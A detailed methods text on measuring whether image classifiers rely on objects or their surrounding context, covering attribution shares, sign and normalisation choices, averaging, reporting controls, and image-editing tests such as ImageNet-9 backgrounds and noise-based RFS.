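An attribution map with the same positive score at every pixel gives a share of 0.14 to an object that fills 14% of the picture and 0.64 to one that fills 64%. Someone comparing the two shares would think the network relied far more on the second object. A share that rises and falls with the size of the object's mask, across pictures or classes, is a sign of this problem.

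In ordinary classification photographs, as Arras and colleagues point out, the object often takes up much of the frame, so even a uniform map can give it a large share of the attribution. Some researchers therefore leave out images with large objects. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which introduces an attribution method and tests it against bounding boxes, uses only the 11,849 ImageNet validation images whose box covers less than 33% of the frame. Adhikari and Mopuri require more than 30% context, which still allows an object to fill nearly 70% of the image and a uniform map to get a share of nearly 0.70. Even under the stricter rule, the share expected by chance depends on the object's size, and can be 0.05 for one image and 0.30 for another.

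Dividing the share *s* by the fraction *a* of the picture that the object fills corrects for object size in that a uniform map then has a ratio of 1 at any size. But *s* cannot exceed 1 if no attribution score is negative, so *s*/*a* cannot exceed 1/*a*, which is 7.1 for the small object and only 1.6 for the large one. Two networks that put all their attribution on the object would get very different ratios if one were tested on the small object and the other on the large one, and small objects would dominate any average.

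The density ratio has no such ceiling, but it grows without limit as the context mass approaches zero. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) uses the inverse ratio, dividing mean relevance per pixel outside a bounding box by mean relevance per pixel inside it, and takes a high value to mean that the classifier uses a lot of context. It warns that the box around a slim object at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, also contains a good deal of sky. This can make the ratio too high if the sky has little attribution, because it lowers the mean inside the box, or too low if the sky has a lot, because its attribution is counted as the aeroplane's.

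A third option is to subtract chance and divide by the largest possible gap, (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), much as RFS does with accuracies. This gives 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map entirely on the object, whatever the object's size.

| Map | Object fills | *s* | *s*/*a* | Density ratio | (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 14% | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform | 64% | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
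| Mostly on the object | 14% | 0.80 | 5.7 | 24.6 | 0.77 |
| Mostly on the object | 64% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| Entirely on the object | 14% | 1.00 | 7.1 | no limit | 1 |
| Entirely on the object | 64% | 1.00 | 1.6 | no limit | 1 |

The rescaled share is the easiest of these to average, but its range below chance depends on the object's size. Its minimum is −0.16 for the small object and −1.78 for the large one.

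Choosing between the attribution share and the density ratio can reverse a conclusion. Adhikari and Mopuri found that the context share hardly differed between large and small objects, and concluded that object size alone does not predict dependence on context. If the object share were 0.60 at both sizes, the density ratio would be 9.2 for an object that fills 14% of the picture and 0.84 for one that fills 64%. Per pixel, the context would matter far less than the small object but slightly more than the large one. Both descriptions are correct, but readers can convert one into the other only if the paper reports the object's area.

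### Positive and negative scores that cancel

Suppose the object's scores add up to +10 and the context's to −9. The signed total is 1, so the object share is 10. If the context's scores added up to −11 instead, the total would be −1 and the object share would be −10, even though the map had barely changed. A share below 0 or above 1 and an average that jumps when one picture is left out are both signs of this fault.

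For attribution methods that satisfy completeness, the signed attributions sum to the network's score for the picture minus its score for the baseline. Because the share divides by this total, it is unstable when the two scores are close. On a two-class dataset, the difference between the logits is near zero when the network gives both classes nearly equal probability. If that difference is also near zero for the baseline, the share is unstable on borderline pictures, where the context is most likely to determine the label.

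Attributions can also mislead when their total has the wrong sign. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, attribute a language model's next word to the words before it. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so the relevance scores for the raw logit summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, and the map came out inverted. They instead explained the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

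Averaging signed shares over many pictures may not make them more reliable. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) use a relevant fact in a proof about neuron weights in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*: the ratio of two normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. If object and context masses behaved like independent normal variables around zero with equal spread, half of all signed shares would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the average over 10,000 pictures would be as erratic as the share for a single picture.

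That is the worst case. Binder and colleagues also show that in a ReLU network without positive biases, the scores for a positive logit must sum to a positive number if the method passes on all the relevance it receives. Shares are therefore much safer for confidently predicted classes than for close calls.

Cancellation between positive and negative scores inside a region is harder to see. If the object contains scores of +50 and −40 and the context contains +20 and −17.5, their masses are 10 and 2.5, and the object's share is 0.80, which looks ordinary. But if the object's negative score grows by a fifth, to −48, its mass falls to 2 and its share to 0.44. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines a measure that can reveal this cancellation, the positive percentage, which is the sum of positive scores in the object's box divided by the sum of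 absolute scores there. In the original example it is 50/90, or 0.56, for the object, and the same calculation gives 0.53 for the context. A value near 0.5 means that the region's positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so its mass is small compared with either.

### Absolute values and the noise they collect

Taking absolute values removes the cancellation. With an object mass of +10, the object share is 0.53 when the context mass is −9 and 0.48 when it is −11, so a small change in the map changes the share only slightly. But it also makes errors add up that would otherwise cancel.

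If an object fills 14% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 43,000 pixels are context. In this example, the object's attribution scores are all positive and sum to 40. The network ignores the context, but each context pixel has a random score of +0.001 or −0.001. With their signs kept, the context scores nearly cancel, summing to around 0.2 or −0.2, and the object's share of the total is about 1. Their absolute values sum to 43, which lowers the object's share to 0.48. Dropping the negative scores removes only half of the noise and gives a share of 0.65.

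Such noise is common. Binder and colleagues note that gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, and that this carries over to gradient × input and, to a lesser degree, integrated gradients. A large gap between the signed and the absolute share suggests noise, real evidence against the class, or both.

Summing the scores within small patches before taking absolute values separates noise from real evidence to some extent. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the context in the example has about 168 patches, and the noise within each one mostly cancels. The absolute context mass falls from 43 to about 2, and the object's share recovers to 0.95. However, real evidence for and against the class also cancels if it lies within one patch, and patches on the object's outline belong to both regions. It therefore makes sense to try two or three patch sizes.

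Using patches does not reduce errors that all have the same sign. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours and ignores a dark grey background. Their "precision" is the object share of absolute scores, where the object is the coloured patches. For integrated gradients, it was much higher with a baseline of the same dark grey than with a black one. Black and the dark grey differ by only 20 steps out of 255, but the small attributions this difference produces add up over a wide background.

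Absolute values can hide attributions with the wrong sign. On the same hand-built network, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels well when they ignored the signs, but failed their test when they counted them. It often gave neighbouring pixels of similar colour opposite signs. A high absolute share can therefore come from a map that confuses evidence for the class with evidence against it.

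Some methods discard negative contributions before anyone computes a ratio. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) varied *γ*, the LRP setting that controls how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. High values, up to the limit where only positive contributions count, placed attribution accurately in a test that arranges several photographs in a grid. A map made this way gives nearly the same share under every sign rule because the method has already removed the negative evidence, so the agreement does not show that the share is robust. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that negative contributions matter for the decision and help to locate the object, so discarding them loses useful information.

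### A soft floor under the denominator

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise between signed and absolute totals. Their method passes credit backwards through a network and at each step divides it among the parts that contributed, in proportion to their signed contributions *r*ᵢ. When these nearly cancel, the step multiplies the credit by a large factor, and over many layers the factors compound. They therefore replace the plain sum in the denominator with

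*D* = sign(Σ*r*ᵢ) · max( |Σ*r*ᵢ| , *β* · Σ|*r*ᵢ| )

The denominator's magnitude is always at least *β* times the absolute mass, so no share can exceed 1/*β*. Their setting of *β* = 0.8 gives a limit of 1.25. When there is little cancellation, the formula gives the ordinary signed total.

Chen and colleagues built this formula for language models, but it works for any signed contributions, including the masses of two image regions. With an object mass of +10 and a context mass of −9, the signed total is 1 and the absolute mass is 19, so the floor is 15.2. The object share is then 0.658 and the context share is −0.592. Because of the floor, the shares add up to 0.066 instead of 1, so subtracting the object share from 1 does not give the context share. The sum should appear beside the shares, since the further it falls below 1, the more cancellation there was.

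The floor doesn't remove the jump at zero either, because *D* keeps the sign of the total.

| Denominator | Object, context and their sum when the context mass is −9 | The same when the context mass is −11 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed total | 10, −9, 1 | −10, 11, 1 |
| Soft floor, *β* = 0.8 | 0.658, −0.592, 0.066 | −0.595, 0.655, 0.060 |
| Positive mass only | 1.00, −0.90, 0.10 | 1.00, −1.10, −0.10 |

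The last row instead divides each signed score by the total positive credit, as Chen and colleagues do with their final scores for words. This seems the better choice for two image regions, because the object's share does not change when the context mass crosses −10. It still fails when there is hardly any evidence for the class, because the total positive credit is then close to zero.

A floor of 0.8 is also high for image shares. It takes effect once negative contributions exceed a tenth of the absolute mass, whereas a floor of 0.2 takes effect only when they exceed two fifths. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on 15 short texts, checking whether deleting the most-credited words first lowered the model's prediction faster than deleting the least-credited first. This held for 53% of the texts without a floor, which is about chance, and for all of them with every floor they tried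 from 0.2 upwards. The result supports having a floor more than it supports any particular value, because the sample is small and their method chains many divisions, whereas an image share involves only one.

The object share also depends on what counts as a contribution. In the 16-pixel map used earlier to compare the scoring formulas, the object has a signed mass of 8 and the context 2. If each region counts as one contribution, the two don't cancel, and the object share stays at 0.80. If each pixel counts as one, the absolute mass is 20, the floor is 16, and the shares become 0.50 and 0.125.

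*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* instead redefines the contributions so that LRP never divides by values close to zero, and it needs no setting like *β*. This avoids the problem in the map, but dividing the object mass by a signed total brings it back, because that total can also be close to zero.

### Lost magnitude

An object share does not show how much attribution there is in total. A network with an attribution mass of 8 on the object and 2 on the context has an object share of 0.80, and so does a network with masses of 0.8 and 0.2. If the attribution method is complete, the masses sum to the difference between the network's scores for the picture and the baseline. The first network then scores the picture 10 above the baseline and the second only 1 above it, so the second may be close to guessing.

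Ratios are even more misleading when they are compared. Suppose a photograph becomes blurred, and the object's attribution mass falls from 8 to 2 while the context's stays at 2. The context contributes exactly what it did before, but its share rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which could be misread as the network turning to the context when the object became unclear. The share alone doesn't show which mass changed, so one has to look at both masses or plot the share against their total.

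The opposite error is to assume that nothing changed because the share is steady. Adhikari and Mopuri divide by the total attribution because the total differs from image to image. They report that dependence on context remained relatively stable across their modified contexts, whether or not the network classified the images correctly. If the masses had halved from 8 and 2 to 4 and 1, the share would not have changed.

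Attribution masses need a common unit before they can be compared. A complete method applied to logits gives masses in logits, but Grad-CAM has no natural unit. Gradients of a probability shrink as the network grows confident. For two classes, they contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.0099 at *p* = 0.99. The mass would therefore fall about 25-fold for a reason unrelated to the object or the context. Dividing by the total helps here because it cancels this factor.

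Even with a good unit, removing an object with a share of 0.80 may not lower the output by 80%. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, call the missing property proportionality, which means that equal shares of attribution should go with equal changes in the output. For a score of 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ with both inputs at 1, proportionality requires attributions in the ratio 2 to 1. A method that gave 10 to 1 would rank the inputs correctly but get the ratio wrong.

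Wang and colleagues blank pixels from the highest score downwards until a chosen fraction of the positive attribution is gone. They then start again from the lowest positive score upwards, stop at the same fraction, and compare the two outputs. On 9,600 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients did not do significantly better on this test than gradient × input. Their explanation is that completeness fixes only the sum over all pixels, not how that sum is divided among them. A feature's share of the attribution can match its effect on the output even less closely when features are correlated, as they often are in tabular data.

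### Extreme pixels and division by the maximum

The object share is a ratio of sums, so it is sensitive to the largest scores. If every pixel in a 224 by 224 image scores 0.001 and the object fills 14% of the image, the object share is 0.14. Raising the score of one object pixel to 50 increases the share to 0.57.

*Restricting the Flow* found this problem in real attribution maps. It considered measuring the share of attribution inside the bounding box, but rejected that measure as not robust to extreme values. On ResNet-50, the share ranked plain gradients as the best method because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. The paper used rank accuracy instead, with the box as the mask.

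A disagreement between the share and a measure based on ranks or peaks is therefore worth reporting. *READ* (2026) compared its attribution method for video classifiers with an older one, MambaLRP, on 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects. READ put more of its positive attribution inside the boxes, while MambaLRP had its highest score there more often. Either method could have looked better if the paper had reported only one measure.

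Many programs divide each map by its largest absolute score, usually to display it. This doesn't change the object share, because the factor cancels, but it affects any measure that compares maps or uses a threshold. For example, the IoU of the 16-pixel map is 0.40 with a threshold at half the maximum. If the highest score, which is on the object, rises from 5 to 7, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and only one pixel remains above it. The IoU falls to 0.25, although the object has gained attribution.

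Binder and colleagues consider dividing attribution scores by their maximum suitable only for display. They explain that an average stabilises as the number of pixels grows, whereas the maximum of normally distributed scores keeps rising. The maximum is about 2.2 standard deviations for the 49 cells of a Grad-CAM grid and a little over 4 for 50,000 pixels, so dividing by it shrinks the finer map more, even if both maps contain the same kind of noise.

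To compare maps, they divide each map's scores by the square root of the mean squared score. In a map of 50,000 pixels with typical scores around 1, raising the top score from 5 to 50 increases this divisor by about 2.5% but increases the maximum tenfold. They prefer it to the standard deviation because it measures distance from zero, which is the score for no contribution.

Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 is worse than dividing by the maximum, because it first subtracts the minimum, which shifts every score by a constant. In the 16-pixel map, this adds 2 to every pixel and lowers the object share from 0.80 to 0.38. Plotting code often rescales this way by default, so it is safer to compute shares from the raw scores.

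### Averaging over pictures

Suppose two pictures have object and context masses of (9, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their object shares are 0.90 and 0.10, which average 0.50. Adding the masses first gives the object 9.1 out of 11, a pooled share of 0.83.

The mean of the per-image shares and the pooled share are both legitimate. The mean, which Adhikari and Mopuri use, counts every image equally, including those for which the network produced hardly any attribution. The pooled share weights each image by its total attribution, so confident predictions dominate. A large gap between the two figures indicates that the share varies with the total, and plotting each image's share against its total will show how.

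Averages of object-to-context ratios are much more misleading than averages of shares. Shares of 0.90 and 0.95 are close, but the corresponding ratios are 9 and 19. A picture with a share of 0.999 has a ratio of 999, and adding it to 99 pictures with a ratio of 1 raises the mean ratio to about 11. The mean can even favour opposite sides depending on which way the ratio is written. Two pictures with object-to-context ratios of 9 and 1/9 have a mean of about 4.6, which favours the object, but their context-to-object ratios also have a mean of about 4.6, which favours the context.

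Averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes the contradiction, since log 9 and log 1/9 average to zero. But this fails when a region has no attribution at all, which happens with Grad-CAM. Taking the median ratio avoids both problems. The density ratio also needs to be summarised by its median.

### What to report

A paper should report the object mass and the context mass separately, along with the output being explained and the unit, because readers can't recover the masses from a ratio. It should also give the fraction of the picture that the object fills and the sign rule. If the method produces negative scores, it is worth giving both the signed and the absolute versions.

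A share also needs a control, and the uniform map is a weak one because real maps often put more weight near the centre of the picture, where the objects are. Another control is to slide the mask to random positions in the same picture and recompute the share. If the mask wraps around the edges, the average over all positions equals the object's area exactly, for any map, so only the spread of the results is informative. If the mask has to stay inside the frame, the control captures some of the maps' central weighting. A mask covering 64% of the picture still has at least 44% of its area on the object in any position, so for large objects it is better to keep the mask in place and apply it to the maps of other pictures. *READ* lists controls that ignore the content of the video next to the methods it compares, which serves the same purpose.

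Randomising part of the network gives a stricter control. Binder and colleagues randomised the weights in the upper layers of an image classifier and found that the LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, while lake and grass stayed blank. They did not compute object shares, but the object's share of attribution in such a network could be well above its share of the image area, even though the layers that choose the class have learned nothing. Only the amount by which the trained network's share exceeds the randomised network's would be evidence of what those layers learned. Binder and colleagues also warn against ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change under randomisation, because a noisy method's maps change the most.

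Resampling the pictures gives an interval for the mean or pooled share. Each resample draws *N* pictures at random with replacement from the set of *N* and recomputes the share. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval for the mean is about ±0.05 with 100 pictures and ±0.025 with 400. Each draw should take a whole picture, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. For video, it should take a whole clip. The evaluation in *READ*, for example, covers 4,645 annotated frames from only 300 clips. A comparison of two networks on the same pictures should resample the difference between their shares. Resampling cannot fix a signed share whose denominator passes through zero, and the interval does not cover the variation between training runs on the same data.

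A made-up report on two networks and the same 400 pictures might look like this:

| Signed scores for the logit difference | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean object mass, in logits | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean context mass, in logits | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean object area | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pooled object share, with 95% interval | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) | 0.50 (0.47 to 0.53) |
| Pooled share with maps from other pictures | 0.22 | 0.21 |

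The maps from other pictures give object shares above 0.14, so attribution leans towards the places where objects usually are, but both networks clearly exceed that level. Network 2 has the higher context share because its attribution mass on the object is much smaller than network 1's, while its mass on the context is no larger.

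## How to measure reliance by changing the image

Attribution masses and shares are calculated on an unaltered image. A behavioural test alters one region and has the network label the result. This requires a mask and something to put in the region, but no gradients or sign rule. Researchers use four main edits to answer different questions.

| Edit | Question | Usual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise to one region at a time | Which region costs more accuracy when it is damaged? | RFS |
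| Remove the object | How often can the network find the label from the context? | Context-only accuracy |
| Remove the context | How well does the network do with the object alone? | Object-only accuracy |
| Replace the context | How much accuracy does a mismatched scene cost? | Background gap |

A network can do well on one test and badly on another. Classifier B, the made-up network, ignored water but counted trees as strong evidence for a landbird. Blanking out the sea behind a gull would therefore not reduce its accuracy, but pasting in a forest would.

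### Removing and replacing regions in ImageNet-9

The best-known set of such edits is ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues made in 2020. They merged several hundred ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an automatic outlining program, and made seven altered versions of the pictures. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained on unaltered photographs of the nine classes, where guessing would give 11%.

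| Version | Object | Context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | Scene from the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | Scene from a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | Scene from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black, in the object's outline | Unchanged | 55.8% |
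| Only-BG-T | Box filled with strips of the context | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 34.0% |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which is 14.3 percentage points for this network. Accuracy falls by 20.7 points from the original pictures to Mixed-Rand, but it already falls by 6.4 points on Mixed-Same, where the scene still fits the class. That smaller drop probably comes from rough edges and other traces of the editing, or from scenes that suit the class but not the particular object.

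The gap combines two effects, which the black-context version helps to separate. Accuracy falls by 5.8 points when a black background replaces a fitting scene, and by another 8.5 when a random scene replaces the black background. So for this network, most of the gap seems to come from scenes associated with a wrong class rather than from the loss of helpful ones. The split is rough, because black surroundings are also unusual. If the "random" class can be the object's own, a ninth of the scenes would fit, and the gap would slightly understate the effect of a mismatch. Correcting for that would raise it to about 16 points.

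Xiao and colleagues' estimate that networks need the context for 35% of pictures is probably too high, for a similar reason. They counted a picture as needing its context if the network labelled the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version wrongly, but a rough edge or a misleading new scene can cause that error too. The estimate also comes from a weaker network, trained on about a quarter as many pictures.

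The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points across the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, and from 6 to 14 points across networks trained on all of ImageNet. They tested whether finer classes or more training pictures explained the difference, and neither accounted for much of it. The labels available to a network may also matter. A network with all 1,000 ImageNet classes can label a picture that is mostly lake as "lakeside", while a network with nine classes has to label it as an animal or an object.

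### The worst scene for each object

The 87.5% figure for adversarial backgrounds measures something different from the gap. It is the share of objects for which at least one background makes the network predict that background's class, so it doesn't mean that the network fails on 87.5% of pictures with mismatched backgrounds. On Mixed-Rand, a similar network was right about three quarters of the time.

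The worst-case failure rate rises with the number of scenes tried. The ImageNet-9 test set has 450 pictures per class, which gives up to 3,600 scenes from other classes for each object. If each scene fooled the network on a random 0.1% of objects, about 97% of the objects would be misclassified in at least one scene. Real scenes vary far more in their effect. The most damaging insect scene fooled the network on 52% of the objects that were not insects, and all the insect scenes together fooled it on 67%. A report of a worst case should therefore include the number of scenes and the average failure rate.

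These networks are now six years old, and in the newest comparison the effect of changing the background depended heavily on the type of model. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with a diffusion classifier, which is an image generator used as a classifier. The diffusion classifier adds noise to a picture, tries to remove the noise under a text prompt for each class, and picks the class whose prompt gives the smallest reconstruction error. Changing the background lowered its accuracy by 15 to 19 points, considerably more than it lowered OpenCLIP's. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier reached 81.3%, still below its accuracy on unaltered pictures, while OpenCLIP reached 97.1%, about the same as on unaltered pictures.

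The paper's explanation is that the classifier adds up its errors over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object whatever the object looks like. This seems plausible, although a generator trained on natural scenes may also handle an emptied background badly for reasons unrelated to reliance.

### Accuracy on the context alone

Context-only accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes and what data the network was trained on. On the tiled version of ImageNet-9, networks trained on the nine classes scored 42% to 46%, and networks trained on all of ImageNet scored 12% to 21%. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) covered the object with a white patch but kept all 1,000 classes. A small network, ResNet-18, scored 0.9%, and the strongest network they list scored 5.9%. Chance is 0.1%, so the strongest network's accuracy was 59 times chance,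 a gain of 5.8 percentage points from the context.

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, argue for comparing such margins in percentage points, because a ratio to chance exaggerates small gains when there are many classes. They trained four convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters, on eight collections of plant photographs. They then cut patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre of each test picture, enlarged them to fill the network's input, and tested the networks on them without any training on patches.

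| Collection | Classes | Chance | Whole pictures | Patches | Patches, with equal numbers per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Two networks at chance, two above |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | Near chance |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | All four networks above chance |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | One network above chance, one barely |
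| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | – |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | – |
| Oxford-102 | 102 | 1.0% | 86.2% | 1.7% | – |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | – |

The fifth column defines chance as one divided by the number of classes, which is easy to beat if one class is much more common than the others. The results for WeedCrop and DeepWeeds may therefore be less alarming than they look. If half the test pictures belong to one class, a network that always answers with that class is right half the time without using anything in the picture. The share of test pictures in the most common class is a better baseline.

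Dalal and colleagues checked for this in two ways on the four collections with the largest margins. First, they averaged recall (the fraction of a class that the network labels correctly) across classes, counting each class equally. On DeepWeeds patches this average was near 11%, which a network would get by always giving the same one of nine answers. Second, they randomly discarded pictures until all classes were the same size, and accuracy on DeepWeeds fell to about chance. Nearly all of its 40-point margin therefore came from class frequencies rather than information in the patches.

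On WeedCrop, two networks had 50% accuracy, 25% average precision and 33% average F1 after balancing. (Precision is the fraction of the images given a label that actually belong to that class, and F1 combines precision with recall.) A network that always gave the same answer would get exactly these scores on two equal classes. The other two networks kept a precision of 77% to 78%, but their F1 was only about 45% to 54%. A network would get such scores if it recognised 12% to 22% of one class and gave the other answer to everything else, and its accuracy would then be only 56% to 61%.

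OpenSprayer is the clearest case of patches containing information about the class, because all four networks stayed above chance on balanced pictures. It is less certain that this information counts as context, because a corner of a field photograph can contain part of the weed, and the centre patch often shows the object itself. Dalal and colleagues therefore call the patches "background-dominated". They drew each balanced set only once, so random variation could explain some of the smaller differences.

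A low score on such patches doesn't prove that the context is uninformative, because the network may be unable to recognise what is in a patch enlarged elevenfold. Training a second network on the context alone tests the data more directly. *ICONIC-444* (2026) does this for a large collection of photographs of objects such as almonds and wheat grains. Networks trained on pictures with the almonds visible scored only around 14% when the almonds were covered in uniform blue, and a network trained on the blue-covered pictures also did poorly. This is good evidence that these backgrounds contain little a network could use. A high score from the second network would have shown only that the context predicts the label, not that the original networks use it.

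### Noise in one region

Noise can degrade a region gradually instead of removing it entirely. Moayeri and colleagues measured RFS on RIVAL10, a collection of photographs with outlined objects in ten everyday classes, including ship, cat and truck. They took networks trained by other groups, froze the weights and fitted only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every network then labelled more than 90% of the unaltered test pictures correctly.

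For each test, they added random noise to each pixel either only inside or only outside the object, with each pixel's noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. They used seven values of *σ*, from 30 to 210 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, with ten draws at each. With about 5,000 test pictures, this came to 350,000 trials per network.

If a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the context, a_fg the accuracy with noise on the object, and *m* their mean, then

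RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(*m*, 1 − *m*))

The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies, given their mean. For example, a network that scores 0.80 under context noise and 0.50 under object noise has a mean of 0.65. At that mean, the accuracies could be at most 0.70 apart (1.00 and 0.30), so the network's RFS is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. A negative RFS means that noise on the context lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

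Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups. A ResNet trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns without labels by giving similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph, had the next lowest. CLIP, which does the same for photographs and their captions, also tended to have a lower RFS than ordinary training, both in ResNets and in vision transformers (which cut a picture into patches and let the patches exchange information). Grad-CAM maps differed far less across the same networks. RFS also varied by class. For ships, noise on the context hurt many networks more than noise on the ship.

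Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used noise to test individual features instead of whole regions. They took neurons from an adversarially trained network and asked workers whether each one responded to part of the object, a separate object or the background. The neurons' activation maps then served as masks for where to add noise. For the class "drake", adding noise to any of the context features lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, but only by less than 5 when the noise was on any of the drake's own features.

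*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extends the masks to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and applies the RFS formula to them. It calls the result relative core sensitivity (RCS), where "core" features always belong to the object. Across 42 networks, RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, in line with the RIVAL10 results.

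The noise level could explain most of the apparent conflict between this result for transformers and RIVAL10, where transformers did comparatively well under strong noise. Singla and colleagues used a single level, about 64 on the scale of 0 to 255, which is near the bottom of the RIVAL10 range. Moayeri and colleagues also found that transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets at low levels. The transformers' RFS rose as the noise grew stronger, while the ResNets' RFS hardly changed. A ranking of the two designs at one noise level is therefore weak evidence for their ranking at another.

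The masks differ too, because Singla and colleagues widened each one in 15 steps of 2 pixels to include parts of the object that activation maps often miss. An 80-pixel square would become a 140-pixel square, covering 39% of a 224-pixel picture instead of 13%. Where the original mask already covered the object, the widened one includes its immediate surroundings, so RCS counts reliance on the water right around a gull as reliance on the gull.

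### The faults of RFS

RFS corrects for differences in how well networks withstand noise. But like an attribution share, it is a ratio and does not show magnitude.

| Accuracy, context noise | Accuracy, object noise | Gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The first two networks have the same RFS, although one's accuracy gap is five times the other's. The third has the highest possible RFS because it makes no errors under context noise, even though object noise hardly affects it either. When both accuracies are close to 1, a few pictures can change the RFS a lot. With 1,000 pictures and accuracies of 0.995 under context noise and 0.985 under object noise, the RFS is 0.50. If the network gets five more pictures right under object noise, the RFS drops to 0.33.

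In the last row, object noise lowers accuracy to 0.10. Guessing gives the same accuracy with ten equally common classes, so the noise has destroyed everything the network could use in the object. The RFS is still only 0.50, because the formula is scaled as if accuracy could fall to zero. The effect is worse on a two-class dataset such as Waterbirds, where accuracies of 0.60 and 0.50 give an RFS of only 0.11, even though object noise has reduced the network to guessing.

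RFS also leaves out accuracy on unaltered pictures. The first network in the table has an RFS of 0.43 whatever it scored without noise. If that score was 0.80, context noise did not lower its accuracy, but if it was 0.95, context noise lowered it by 15 percentage points. Reporting all three accuracies at each noise level solves this problem, and RFS can be included if a single figure is useful for ranking.

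### Side effects of the edits

Every edit changes more than the evidence it is meant to change, which is clearest with uniform fills. Sehwag and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on photographs from VOC12, another standard collection. It labelled 95% of the originals correctly, 75% with a white background and 46% with a texture as the background. Both edits remove the whole scene, so the 29-point difference between them can't come from the loss of context. The texture may resemble some other class or make the object's outline harder to find. Object-only accuracy therefore depends on the fill, so it's worth trying at least two.

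Removing the object leaves different traces. In ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 scored 55.8% when a black silhouette replaced the object but 34.0% when a black box did. The silhouette shows the object's shape, but this may not explain the whole difference because the box also hides more of the context. Even a box shows the object's size. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds, which had never seen a natural scene, scored about 23% on the context-only pictures, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

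*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) studies the task of telling individual jaguars apart by their coats. Cutting the jaguar out of an image leaves a hole that could reveal the animal's pose or how the camera framed it, so the paper uses inpainting, in which a program fills the hole with plausible scenery. It divides the retrieval score on the inpainted backgrounds by the score on the jaguars alone, and also gives the ratio with the silhouette left in for comparison. Scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give the same ratio as 0.4 and 0.8, so both scores should be reported too.

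Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because a program that has learned what usually sits on a flower may fill the hole with an insect. The hole can also be too large to fill convincingly. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture. The same problem arises when someone pastes an object into a scene that used to contain another. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* fills the old object's place with generated scenery before pasting in the new one, though it does so to make training pictures.

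Shetty and colleagues' test compares two edited pictures, so both contain traces of inpainting. Their classifier gives a separate score to each of 80 kinds of object. For a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, they remove the monitor in one copy and the keyboard in the other. The "keyboard" score should be higher in the copy that still has the keyboard. Averaged over the classes, 34% of cases failed this test for at least one of the other objects in the picture, and 24% failed when the scores from removing each of the other objects were averaged. The comparison controls for the effects of inpainting well but not perfectly, because the holes differ in size and position.

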